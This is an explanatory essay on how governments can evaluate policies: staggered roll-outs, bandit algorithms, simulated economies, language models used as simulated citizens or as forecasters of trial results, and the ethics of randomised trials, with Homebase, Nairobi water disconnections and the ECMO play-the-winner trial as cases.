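**Staggered roll-outs** let researchers compare changes over time. Suppose employment rises from 20 to 26 percent in towns that start a programme in January, and from 22 to 25 percent in towns that must wait until July. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the programme, which is doubtful if officials started where jobs were already growing. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects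 in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) includes two recent studies that compare changes in this way, one on banning phones in schools and one on restricting purchases of sugary drinks with US food benefits.

**Differences between caseworkers** can show the effect of B if clients are matched with caseworkers more or less at random. Suppose one caseworker refers 60 percent of clients to B, and 24 percent of that caseworker's clients find work. Another refers 30 percent, and 22.5 percent find work. The estimated effect of B is 1.5 ÷ 0.30 = 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to borderline clients, whom the first caseworker would refer and the second would not. It assumes that the first would refer everyone the second would, and that the two are otherwise equally helpful.

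Comparing people just above and just below an income cut-off is similarly limited, because it shows how a benefit affects people near the cut-off but not how it affects the poorest. Chetty and colleagues add that sharp cut-offs are hard to find. All of these methods also require the policy to exist somewhere already, so they can't evaluate a new idea.

### When people vary enough

A service that always gives each person the programme that looks best for them avoids experimenting on anyone, but it risks permanently abandoning the better programme. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that enough variety among people can prevent this.

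Suppose an employment service assigns each jobseeker to whichever of two programmes it predicts will lead to higher earnings. Jobseekers have a score for work experience, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and each programme changes a person's earnings by some multiple of that score. Whatever multiples the service estimates, one programme will look better for everyone with a positive score and the other for everyone with a negative score. Each programme therefore keeps getting half of the jobseekers, and the service can use their results to correct its early mistakes.

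The proof covers two arms. It assumes that people arrive independently from an unchanging population, that few of them are close to a tie between the arms, and that outcomes follow a linear pattern or a close relative of one, such as a logistic curve. It also requires what Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi call covariate diversity. If X is the list of a person's characteristics, then for every direction u,

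smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ × 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀ > 0

In the term 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0), u is the difference between the two arms' estimated effects, so the term selects the people for whom one arm looks at least as good as the other. The condition means that, however wrong the estimates are, each arm looks best for a group varied enough to learn from. That group makes up at least λ₀/x² of the population, where x is the largest possible length of X. In the example, λ₀ is 1/6 and x is 1, so the theorem guarantees each programme at least a sixth of the jobseekers. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, as in Lai and Robbins's limit.

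This condition fails if one programme could be better for everyone by the same amount, as B is in the original employment example, because a few unlucky results could then make B look worse for everyone. Slivkins and colleagues give a more general test, under which always choosing the programme that looks best so far works if learning a worse programme's true success rate would be enough to show that it is worse. For example, if the service knew that the two programmes' rates added up to 45 percent, learning that A's was 20 percent would show that B's was 25 percent. Usually, though, the service can't infer anything about B's rate from A's.

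An agency may not know in advance whether its population is diverse enough for it to learn without experimenting. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts by always choosing the option that looks best so far. It keeps checking whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they are not. The researchers also cite tests by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which always choosing the option that looked best beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. These results are encouraging, but the tests were not run on public programmes, where conditions may change, as infection rates did among travellers to Greece.

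Avoiding exploration also makes it harder to evaluate other policies later. Everyone with the same characteristics gets the same programme at any given time, so the records contain few similar people who received different programmes, and off-policy evaluation depends on such comparisons.

### Simulated economies

A simulated economy replaces people with software households and firms that respond to taxes, benefits and prices. An algorithm can then try thousands of policies without harming anyone, but the results depend on how the designers think people behave.

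Suppose a government wants to raise as much revenue as possible from a tax, and a tax at rate t shrinks the taxed activity to 1 − et of its original size, where e measures how strongly the activity responds to the tax. Revenue is proportional to t(1 − et), which is highest at t = 1/(2e). A simulation whose designers assume that e is 0.8 will recommend a rate of 62.5 percent. If e is really 1.25, the best rate is 40 percent, and the recommended rate would raise about 32 percent less revenue than the best one. Running the simulation more often would not expose the mistake, because e is an input.

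*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) likewise concludes that the method's successes depend on accurate simulators. However, *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar) shows that a simulator trained to predict the next step as accurately as possible can still rank policies poorly. An agency also generally can't prove a simulator right by comparing it with ordinary records. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a basic limit of causal inference. The records show what happened to people under the policy they got, while the simulator has to predict what would have happened under another.

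### Language models as stand-ins for citizens

Researchers can ask a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would, rather than programming behaviour by hand. They run the simulated person through each version of an experiment and compare the answers. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overstated the size of the effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. Correlations were lower for a second set of 606 effects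 from 15 very large studies.

A high correlation helps an agency rank messages, but it does not show whether the best one is worth its cost. Realistic answers don't show that either. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 66 has realistic answers but triples the effect, while one that gives 50 and 52 has answers that are 10 points too low but gets the effect right.

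In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found this problem in practice. They simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour in 62 countries. The table shows average errors on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Error in individual answers | Error in estimated effects |
|---|---|---|
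| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The regressions were fitted to real answers, which an agency testing something new would not have. The language models' answers were still almost as realistic as the regressions', but their errors about effects were twice as large. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers made individual answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

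The errors were largest for behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji instructed the model to reason from values to beliefs to actions. The models seem to greatly overstate how consistently people act on their opinions. A government that used such a simulation to test an energy-saving campaign could mistake agreement for lower energy use.

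All three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also used an older model, GPT-4o, which failed to reproduce people's biases and added some of its own.

Singapore's government uses simulated citizens more cautiously. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes Echo, a tool that shows draft announcements to AI personas built from the transcripts of real focus groups. In a test on a $2 billion scheme to help employers raise low wages, a small-business owner persona objected to costs and regulation. Another, a critical intellectual, asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Officials can use such reactions to improve a draft or prepare questions for a real focus group, which can take months to organise and analyse. The agency treats the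 reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and says they do not represent public opinion.

### Forecasting a trial's result

A language model can also predict an experiment's result without simulating anyone. Vivalt gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, whose results appeared after the models' knowledge cut-offs. For GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, the median error across 862 forecasts was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other studies.

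If 20 percent of people find work, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about two percentage points. Forecasts that accurate would often be enough to detect B's five-point advantage over A, but not a half-point advantage, which would still mean 500 jobs among 100,000 people. The average error was nearly twice the median because a few forecasts missed badly. For five of the six models, results fell within the 80 percent ranges 75 to 83 percent of the time. Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, so they gave some warning of the bad misses.

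These forecasts are good enough to inform a decision when no trial exists. But Vivalt could test them only on studies with detailed plans and measurable results, which may be the easiest to predict. The models also presumably learned from many published trials, so forecasts might become less reliable if governments stopped running new ones. Vivalt suggests focusing research on questions where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy decision.

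## When is it fair to randomise a public policy?

In 2010, the research firm Abt Associates ran a randomised trial of Homebase for New York City's Department of Homeless Services. Homebase gives households at risk of losing their homes a case manager, who can arrange legal referrals, help with finding work and limited payments towards rent arrears or moving costs. Between June and September, staff at 11 sites enrolled 415 eligible households. A computer randomly gave 208 of them access to Homebase and left the other 207 without it, although they could still ask other agencies for help (Rolston, Geyer and Locke, 2013, *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program*).

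When newspapers reported the trial later that year, Manhattan's borough president, Scott Stringer, demanded that the city stop it and accused officials of "making guinea pigs" of residents, according to The Real Deal's *City denies aid while testing housing program* (2010). The city replied that it needed to know whether the $23 million programme was helping the people it was meant for. Advocates for the homeless were puzzled because the city had already called Homebase "highly successful", as Legal Services NYC's *LSNYC Bronx Client and Attorney Featured in Times Homebase Article* notes. Innovations for Poverty Action (2010), a research organisation that runs many such trials, responded to the critics by arguing that money is scarce and some people will always go without help.

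The researchers analysed the 295 households that had children. NLIHC's *NYC Homelessness Prevention Program Reduces Entry into Shelter System* (2013) reports that, over about two years, families with access to Homebase spent an average of 9.6 nights in shelters, compared with 32.2 for the control families. Its table shows that 8.0 percent of families with access and 14.5 percent of control families spent at least one night in a shelter. That difference means about nine of the 145 control families might have avoided a shelter with Homebase. Whether the city wronged those families depends on what it already knew in 2010 and what it owed them.

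### Clinical equipoise

This problem first arose in medicine, where a doctor's duty to act in each patient's best medical interests seems to rule out choosing treatments at random. In 1987, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman tried to reconcile the two with a condition he called clinical equipoise, under which a trial comparing two treatments is ethical only if the expert medical community honestly disagrees about which is better. MacKay (2018) recalls in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* that critics later used this condition to object to randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of ways to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. The trials gave some women in low-income countries a placebo, although doctors knew that a full course of the drug AZT worked better.

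It can be fair to randomise a policy even when experts aren't evenly split. In MacKay's *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, equipoise can hold when 70 percent of experts favour one option, or when all of them are 60 percent confident in it. If equipoise required an exact balance, researchers could start very few trials and finish fewer, because early results would favour one option.

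Experts can be in equipoise and still expect exploration to produce worse results than using the policy they favour. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that employment programme B beats programme A by five percentage points, and a 30 percent chance that A beats B by the same amount. On average they expect B to do better by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. They would expect a trial that places 1,000 people in A to lead to 20 fewer jobs than placing them in B, yet they may still be uncertain enough for equipoise.

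MacKay's *Structured Ethics Appendices in Social Science Papers?* separates two reasons for requiring equipoise. It helps to make the study valuable, because a trial teaches little if experts already know the answer. It also protects participants from being given a treatment that experts know to be worse. A trial can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Even if everyone knows that programme B is better than programme A, a finance ministry might want a trial to measure exactly how much better, but half of the participants would then be in the worse programme. A trial of two equally promising programmes is fair to its participants even if it is too small to detect a difference between them.

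### What a government owes the people in its trials

The philosopher Douglas MacKay bases his version of the principle on the duties of governments, because social scientists who run policy trials are not the participants' doctors and have no duty to treat them. Governments owe their residents such things as personal security, education and health care. Under MacKay's policy equipoise, a government may run or authorise a trial only if every arm is at least in equipoise with the best proven policy that is morally and practically attainable and sustainable. He later shortened this benchmark's name to the "best proven attainable" policy.

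The best proven policy is the one that current evidence shows to be most effective. That evidence can come from trials elsewhere or from studies without randomisation, so a government can't claim to know nothing just because it has never run its own trial. A policy is morally attainable if it respects people's rights. Forcing unemployed people into work at gunpoint could never be the benchmark, even if it raised employment, because it would violate their rights.

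Practical attainability depends on what the government could fund over the long term if it raised and spent money justly and met its other duties. An agency's actual budget does not settle this, because it may be unjust. The words "at least" allow an arm that experts know to be better than the benchmark, such as a generous scheme the government may be unable to afford for everyone.

MacKay's rule can forbid a trial even when experts don't know which of its arms is better. Suppose studies have shown that 25 percent of jobseekers find work with programme B, compared with 15 percent without help, and the government can afford B for everyone. Nobody knows whether a new programme, D, works at all. A trial of D against no help would break the rule, because experts know that B is better than no help. The government would have to test D against B instead, which the rule allows if experts reasonably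 disagree about which is better.

The principle covers only trials of policies that serve a duty of justice, so it does not apply to a trial of new traffic regulations. It also binds outside researchers when a government authorises or funds their work. The hardest part is deciding what justice requires and what a just budget would contain, since people reasonably disagree about both. MacKay accepts this, but thinks a government that owes its residents something has to work out what it owes them before experimenting on them.

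### Did the Homebase trial pass?

MacKay does not judge whether the Homebase trial was fair, but he explains what the answer depends on. He assumes that the city owes its residents access to adequate, permanent housing. Homebase was the benchmark policy if experts could not reasonably doubt that it worked better than nothing and a justly funded city could have offered it to every eligible household. In that case, the trial wronged the control group, and it had little value because the city already knew enough to extend the programme to everyone. If Homebase was not the benchmark and no other affordable policy was known to work, the trial met his standard.

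MacKay cites some evidence that Homebase worked. In a pilot between 2004 and 2007, shelter entry rose more slowly in six districts with the programme than in six similar districts without it. The city had also based the programme on research into why people entered shelters. More than 90 percent of the households the programme served stayed out of shelters for a year.

The last figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because 85.5 percent of the families without Homebase in the trial also stayed out of shelters, and over a longer period. Most households that asked for help would apparently have avoided a shelter anyway, perhaps with help from another agency. The pilot is better evidence, but it compared only 12 districts, which may have differed in other ways. Experts in 2010 could therefore reasonably doubt that Homebase worked, despite the city's claims of success.

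*Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial that offered temporary financial help, averaging nearly $2,000, to people at imminent risk of homelessness. The help reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1 percent. A city that wanted to test similar payments against no help would now need a justification other than uncertainty about whether they work.

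It is less clear whether the city could have afforded to help everyone. Homebase served about 5,500 households a year and turned away 1,500 for lack of funds, so the trial didn't increase the number who went without help. But if the city could have funded the other 1,500 and had a duty to do so, the shortage was part of the wrong done to those households and can't excuse the trial.

### What makes one policy better than another?

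Equipoise is uncertainty about which policy is better, but a policy can have many effects, some well understood and others not. In 2010, for example, Zambia began paying poor households with a child under five about $12 a month. Researchers compared households that started receiving the grant in 2011 with others that had to wait. They already knew that such grants improve consumption, food security and school enrolment, but not how they affect children's health and nutrition.

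MacKay compares three accounts of when one policy is better than another:

| View | One policy is better if experts can reasonably expect it to | Verdict on the Zambian grant |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | do better on every outcome that matters to people's basic interests | Not shown to be better than no grant |
| Advantage | do better on a larger number of the outcomes that the government owes people | Better |
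| Greatest value | achieve a more valuable set of those outcomes, counting both their importance and the size of the effects | Better |

Under the dominance view, uncertainty about children's health would be enough to make the trial fair, even if the government could afford the grant for everyone. MacKay finds this implausible, since people have a strong claim to help that is known to reduce hunger. Researchers could also exploit the view by adding an outcome that nobody understands, which would make almost any trial permissible.

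The advantage view avoids this but counts every outcome equally. A programme that slightly improved school-leavers' test scores and university applications would rank above one that greatly reduced hunger, because it improved two outcomes rather than one. MacKay prefers the greatest value view, which gives outcomes different weights. Someone has to choose those weights, and he suggests drawing on political philosophy, surveys of the people affected and public deliberation, all of which have known weaknesses. The designers of an adaptive experiment also have to choose weights when they define its reward.

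MacKay argues that a trial can be permissible even when one policy looks more likely to be better, because adopting that policy permanently might lock in the worse option. Running a trial first therefore has the higher expected value, but only if enough people will get the policy chosen afterwards to make up for the losses during the trial.

### Equal respect for each participant

The dominance view adapts a test by the philosopher Alex John London. London holds that all people have an equal interest in being able to develop their abilities and to form, pursue and revise a life plan. Under his test, research treats a participant with equal concern if experts are uncertain or disagree about whether any arm open to that person is worse than another at protecting these basic interests. MacKay explains that in medicine, this means at least a reasonable minority of specialists would recommend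 whichever treatment the participant gets.

Under London's test, researchers may not give someone an option that experts know to be worse for that person, however many others would benefit from the results. The regret calculations, by contrast, simply offset one person's loss against another's gain. London's test still allows some sacrifice, because researchers may give someone an option that experts think is probably worse but do not know to be.

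MacKay considers London's test unworkable for policy research, which usually applies a policy to a whole population without examining each person's situation. But judging fairness only across the whole population can hide a known harm. Suppose experts disagree about whether programme A or B is better overall, but know that A is better for people over fifty. A trial that randomised everyone would look fair on average, but it would assign some people over fifty to B. An agency that runs a contextual bandit already treats such groups separately, so it could apply something closer to London's test.

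### Why some economists reject equipoise

Ziliak and Teather-Posadas, two critics of randomised trials in economics, objected to a study that gave free glasses to some rural Chinese students and not to others. They argued that nobody needs a trial to learn that children with poor eyesight benefit from glasses. A World Bank economist replied on the bank's blog that clinical equipoise is the wrong standard for social policy. Because public money is limited, the economist argued, a policy should be judged by how much it achieves and at what cost, compared with other uses of the money.

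MacKay's principle already allows for much of this. If nobody knows whether a government can afford free glasses alongside its other duties, free glasses are not yet the benchmark, and students in the control group lose nothing the government owes them. If the glasses are clearly affordable and researchers only want a more exact estimate of their benefits, the World Bank argument shows why the study would be useful but does not justify leaving some children without glasses.

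Sometimes the uncertainty is about how to deliver something that plainly works. In 2007, the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price of insecticide-treated bed nets at 16 Kenyan antenatal clinics, from nothing to a tenth of the full price. Experts knew that the nets prevented malaria, but disagreed about whether people would value and use a net they got for free. Free nets increased both uptake and use. The experts' disagreement is a good reason to think the random prices were fair. It is a weaker reason for leaving another four clinics without the heavily subsidised nets, since both sides wanted to get nets to more people.

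Equipoise also matters less when a trial aims to explain behaviour rather than choose a policy, or when no government is involved. MacKay (2023), in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, argues that a charity has no duty to provide the benchmark policy, and may randomise as long as it does not expect any arm to leave people worse off than they would otherwise be. The Jordanian job-support trial met this weaker standard even though staff expected cash to work best, because the control group got slightly more than it would have without the trial.

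### Lotteries for scarce help

In 2018, MacKay treated equipoise as a condition that every government trial must meet, with narrow exceptions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, MacKay (2020) notes that a randomised trial distributes benefits as well as producing evidence, and asks when a lottery is a fair way to distribute them. He borrows an answer from the political theorist Peter Stone. A lottery keeps reasons out of a decision, which is appropriate when the available reasons do not favour one choice over another. This can happen when experts don't know which policy is better, or when they know but have no good reason to give it to one person rather than another.

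MacKay derives five sets of conditions, each of which is enough to make randomisation fair. These are the first four:

| Situation | A lottery is fair if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are uncertain how every arm compares with the benchmark | No further condition | A trial of two promising job programmes |
| People get less than the benchmark, and experts are uncertain whether the new policy would improve on what they have | The agency has no power to introduce the benchmark | A US trial that paid food-benefit recipients 30 cents for each dollar they spent on fruit and vegetables |
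| One arm is better than the benchmark | No arm is worse than the benchmark, participants have equal claims to the better arm, and the unequal treatment is necessary to learn something important | Ontario's guaranteed income trial |
| The benchmark policy works but is scarce | No arm is worse than the existing policy, participants have equal claims, and nobody's chance of help is lower than it should be | The gradual roll-out of Progresa |

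The fifth set extends the scarcity rule to policies that fall short of the benchmark, if the agency has no power to do better.

Ontario's trial offered single people up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year, about twice the existing maximum. The province was unsure whether it could afford this for everyone, so MacKay assumes that nobody had a right to it and that a lottery was fair. By contrast, poor Mexican families did have a claim to Progresa's school-attendance payments. The government could not reach every community at once, so it randomly chose 314 of 495 to start in 1998 and made the other 181 wait until 2000. MacKay regards this as fair only if the communities had equally strong claims and none waited longer than the real shortage required.

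MacKay argues that giving everyone the same policy can leave some people worse off than a randomised trial would, without making anyone better off. In MacKay's example, experts expect policies A and B to produce equally good outcomes, scored at 6, but A would really produce 8. If the government gives everyone B, the people who would have got A in a trial miss the better outcome, and the government may never find out that A is better. MacKay is answering people who think that it would be more equal to give everyone the same policy. Finland rejected a plan to test several levels of basic income on the ground that its constitution requires equal treatment.

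Scarcity doesn't always make a lottery fair, either. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo report that villagers usually accept a lottery once they hear that the budget covers only some schools. But MacKay cites a study in Zambia in which some community members thought that help should go to the most disadvantaged. When some people need help more than others, a lottery that gives everyone the same chance ignores their stronger claim.

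MacKay sees a fairness problem in Moving to Opportunity, a US trial that randomly gave housing vouchers to some of 4,608 poor families, because some families may have had a stronger claim to a voucher than others. One remedy would be to limit the lottery to families in similarly urgent need. If no fair design is available, researchers may have to go without the knowledge, and MacKay's first response is "tough". He accepts that the value of a very useful trial might outweigh a minor unfairness, but he wants a rigorous justification because most participants in policy trials are disadvantaged.

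The Homebase trial broke the last condition even though the shortage was real. With 5,500 places a year for 7,000 eligible households, a lottery among all of them would have given each a 79 percent chance of help. Households in the trial had a 50 percent chance. The total number helped did not have to fall, because places the control group did not get could go to others. But people who happened to apply during the trial had worse odds than the shortage made necessary.

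The city could have matched the odds by giving Homebase to about 326 of the 415 households and leaving 89 without it. If outcomes varied equally in both groups, the standard error would have been about 22 percent larger than with an equal split. To get the same precision, the researchers would have needed about 616 households. That fairer design would have taken longer but required no more Homebase places than the city normally provided.

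### Water disconnections in Nairobi

Researchers working for the World Bank partnered with Nairobi's water and sewerage company to test ways to get households in the city's slums to pay their water bills. The company needed the revenue to maintain its service. As MacKay describes the trial, customers in one arm who had not paid received official disconnection notices, and the company then cut off those who still did not pay. Critics argued that people have a moral claim to water even if they cannot or will not pay for it, so no researcher should assign anyone to that arm.

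Three of the study's authors, Coville, Galiani and Gertler, replied that the trial did not change the company's disconnection practices. The company already disconnected customers for non-payment and planned to do so more widely in the slums. In a passage MacKay quotes, they wrote that the study only "affected which nonpaying households received the disconnection notices".

This defence compares how the participants fared with how they would have fared without the trial. MacKay thinks the comparison should be with what people are owed, because otherwise a government could justify almost any experiment by treating people badly beforehand. The trial was probably wrong if the company could have supplied everyone indefinitely without disconnecting anyone. The researchers argued that it could not. Even if the Kenyan state could have paid for universal supply, the company may have lacked the money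 and authority to provide it. MacKay thinks the company probably had no duty to do so. If that is right, there is a good argument that the trial was permissible, but he thinks a final judgement would require a closer look at the facts.

Uncertainty about the result is not enough to make randomising fair. The study was valuable because nobody knew how much the notices would increase payments, but that uncertainty did not protect a household that lost its water. The argument for using lotteries to share out scarce goods does not easily apply either, because the company was distributing a burden and could choose how many people had to bear it. Even if some disconnections were unavoidable, some households would suffer more than others. A family with a baby and no other source of clean water has a stronger claim to stay connected than a household with a well next door, but a simple lottery gives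 them the same chance of being cut off.

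## Is it fairer to move participants toward the policy that seems best?

Every household in the Homebase trial had the same 50 percent chance of getting help throughout the trial. Supporters of adaptive assignment think it is kinder to give later participants better odds of getting whatever is working. Homebase could not have done this, because enrolment closed long before the results came in. When results come sooner, a trial can change the odds as it goes. Doctors call this response-adaptive randomisation, and they have argued for decades about whether it is fairer to patients.

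### The play-the-winner trial

In the early 1980s, at least 80 percent of newborn babies with the most severe form of one kind of lung failure died under conventional treatment. Robert Bartlett, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, was treating such babies with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs rest. His first success with a newborn came in 1975 (Elbourne et al 2002). By the time his team planned a randomised trial, they and two other centres had treated 40 larger babies whom doctors had expected to die, and 28 had survived.

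The team wanted a randomised comparison but did not want to withhold ECMO from every second baby. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their compromise, a rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Start with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. For each baby, draw a ball at random, give that treatment and put the ball back.
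3. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, add an ECMO ball. If the opposite happens, add a conventional ball.
4. Stop drawing when either treatment has gained ten balls, and give everyone that treatment.

The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, so the third had a three in four chance of ECMO. That baby and the next seven all drew ECMO and survived, bringing the number of added balls to ten. The team then gave ECMO to two more babies, who also survived. In total, 11 babies received ECMO and one received conventional treatment.

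Survival here meant leaving hospital. Three of the 11 later died, one after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO and two from conditions that doctors had not diagnosed beforehand.

The rule was always likely to produce a tiny comparison group. If every baby on ECMO survived and every other baby died, the rule would give conventional treatment to an average of two of the first ten babies, with a one in eleven chance of giving it to none. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each would have raised the chance of having at least two babies in the comparison group from 64 to 87 percent.

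### Why doctors ran more trials

Many doctors were not convinced. The commentary *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule* noted that most paediatricians were unlikely to know the method. The comparison also rested on a single death. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die regardless of treatment, there was about an 8 percent chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment, even before allowing for the way the urn linked assignments to results.

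Bartlett and colleagues relied on older records for comparison. More than 90 percent of babies who met their entry criteria had died in their unit before ECMO was available, and they acknowledged that their conclusion depended on this figure. They also counted babies outside the randomised comparison. Of 24 who met the criteria over two years, all 19 on ECMO survived and all five others died. But only one of those five had been randomly assigned to conventional treatment, and the team had excluded two others from the trial because they had other serious conditions.

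The lopsided groups were one reason for a second American trial, according to Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. Doctors in Boston gave babies equal odds of receiving either treatment until four had died in one group. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, compared with none of the nine on ECMO, and the doctors then gave ECMO to everyone. The result favoured ECMO again, but 60 percent of the conventional group had survived, far more than the older records suggested, so the sceptics had been right to distrust those records. In a larger British trial of 185 babies in the 1990s, about a third of those assigned to ECMO died, compared with nearly 60 percent of the others.

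The Michigan trial gave only one baby the worse treatment, but the two later trials assigned about 100 more babies to it. It would be unfair to blame the urn for all of this, because a balanced trial in Michigan might not have settled the matter either, and many of the British babies would have received conventional treatment anyway. Still, when a trial protects its own participants, more patients in later trials may have to receive the worse treatment to produce convincing evidence.

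People still disagree about what to conclude from the episode. *The Story of ECMO* calls the 1985 trial the critical one for a treatment that is now standard. Robertson and colleagues report that statisticians still use it as a leading example against response-adaptive randomisation, and that doctors rarely used the method for the next 20 years. Some large trials of treatments for cancer and pneumonia have since used the method again.

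### How much participants gain

Play-the-winner is one of many adaptive rules, and others behave very differently. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of a standard treatment that works for 25 percent of patients and a new one that works for 35 percent. The table shows the average number of successes and the chance of a serious imbalance in the wrong direction, meaning that the worse treatment got more patients than the better one by over 10 percent of the trial's patients.

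| Rule | Successes, 200 patients | Wrong-way imbalance | Successes, 654 patients | Wrong-way imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 61 | 1.1% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Rule designed to preserve precision | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Everyone gets the better treatment | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

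Thompson sampling most strongly supports the claim that adaptive trials are kinder. Someone who joins the smaller trial at a random point has a 32.5 percent chance of success instead of 30 percent. In about one trial in seven, though, early chance results lead the trial to assign many more patients to the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues point out that this mostly happens when the two treatments are close, so each misplaced patient loses less. When the new treatment worked for more than about 40 percent of patients, assigning patients by coin toss was more likely than any adaptive rule they tested to put many more patients on the worse treatment.

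Play-the-winner hardly changed the odds of being assigned to each treatment in this simulation, although in Michigan it had put only one baby in the comparison group. Both treatments fail for most patients in the simulation, so the urn gains balls of both kinds.

### What uneven groups cost

Uneven groups make a comparison less precise. If outcomes vary equally under both arms, with standard deviation σ, then

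variance of the difference = σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For 1,000 people:

- **Equal split:** σ²/500 + σ²/500 = 0.0040σ²
- **3:1 split:** σ²/750 + σ²/250 = 0.0053σ²

The variance is a third larger, so the 3:1 trial needs 1,333 people to be as precise as the one with equal groups. *Does nirsevimab prevent lower respiratory infections caused by respiratory syncytial virus?* gives the same one-third increase, and a 12 percent increase for a 2:1 split.

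Even with the extra people, a 3:1 split can put fewer participants in the worse arm. If it favours the better arm, 333 people get the worse one, compared with 500 under an equal split. But if it favours the worse arm, 1,000 people get it. The expected number is below 500 only if there is more than a 75 percent chance that the split favours the better arm. For any fixed unequal split, the agency's confidence in the leading arm has to exceed the share of people it sends there. Thompson sampling assigns people to an arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is best, so a split fixed at those probabilities would put the same expected number of people in the worse arm as an equal split.

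This helps explain why *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) objects to the usual defence. An adaptive trial normally gives the worse treatment to a smaller proportion of its participants, but if it has to enrol more people to reach the same precision, it may give that treatment to a larger number.

A trial can send somewhat more people to the better policy without losing precision. Robertson and colleagues describe a rule that divides people in proportion to the square roots of the policies' success rates, which minimises failures for a given level of precision. For the employment service, with success rates of 20 percent for programme A and 25 percent for programme B, the rule would send about 53 percent of people to B. In a trial of 1,000 people, about 28 fewer would get A than under an equal split, and one or two more would find work.

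Designing a trial only for precision can be unkind to its participants. Suppose one treatment cures 70 percent of patients and another cures 90 percent. Results vary more under the worse treatment, so the most precise trial would give it to 60 percent of the patients.

Statisticians have not settled how much this matters in practice. In 2011, Korn and Freidlin compared adaptive odds with fixed 1:1 and 2:1 splits and found no benefit from adapting. The letter *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization* questioned what their results depended on, and *A historical note* (2026) describes the method as still controversial.

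### Early and late arrivals

In the employment example, Thompson sampling raises a jobseeker's chance of getting B from 50 percent at the start to 99.6 percent once 1,000 people have been through each programme. People with equal claims therefore get different odds depending on when they lost their jobs.

Sim considers two ways to judge the gap between earlier and later participants. If only the procedure has to be fair, the gap is acceptable, because the same rule applies to everyone using the evidence available at the time. If the resulting distribution also has to be fair, the gap needs its own justification. Letting people choose when to enrol does not justify it, since people can benefit from waiting only if others go first, and the sickest patients cannot wait.

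The statistician Christopher Palmer replied that medical progress always means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides whether a person falls ill before or after a discovery, whereas researchers decide how a trial distributes its benefits over time.

The objection applies to ordinary trials too. In a fixed trial, the last participant has a 50 percent chance of getting B, and the next person may be certain to get it because the trial is over. An adaptive trial makes the same increase gradually, over many participants. But it also creates a reason to delay enrolling some people. Robertson and colleagues warn that investigators who know which treatment a participant is more likely to get may let this affect whom they enrol. A caseworker could delay a favoured client until the odds of getting B had risen, which would be unfair to other clients and make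 B look better than it is.

### Whether unequal odds mean that experts already know

Results strong enough to justify changing the odds of assignment may also be strong enough to end the uncertainty that justified randomising. Scott Saxman, whose argument Sim discusses, thinks that equipoise is disturbed as soon as the first results lead a trial to favour one arm. The statistician Richard Royall drew the stricter conclusion that a doctor with enough evidence to make treatment B less likely for the next patient should give that patient treatment A. Giving most patients the better treatment helps the group, but not the patients still assigned to B.

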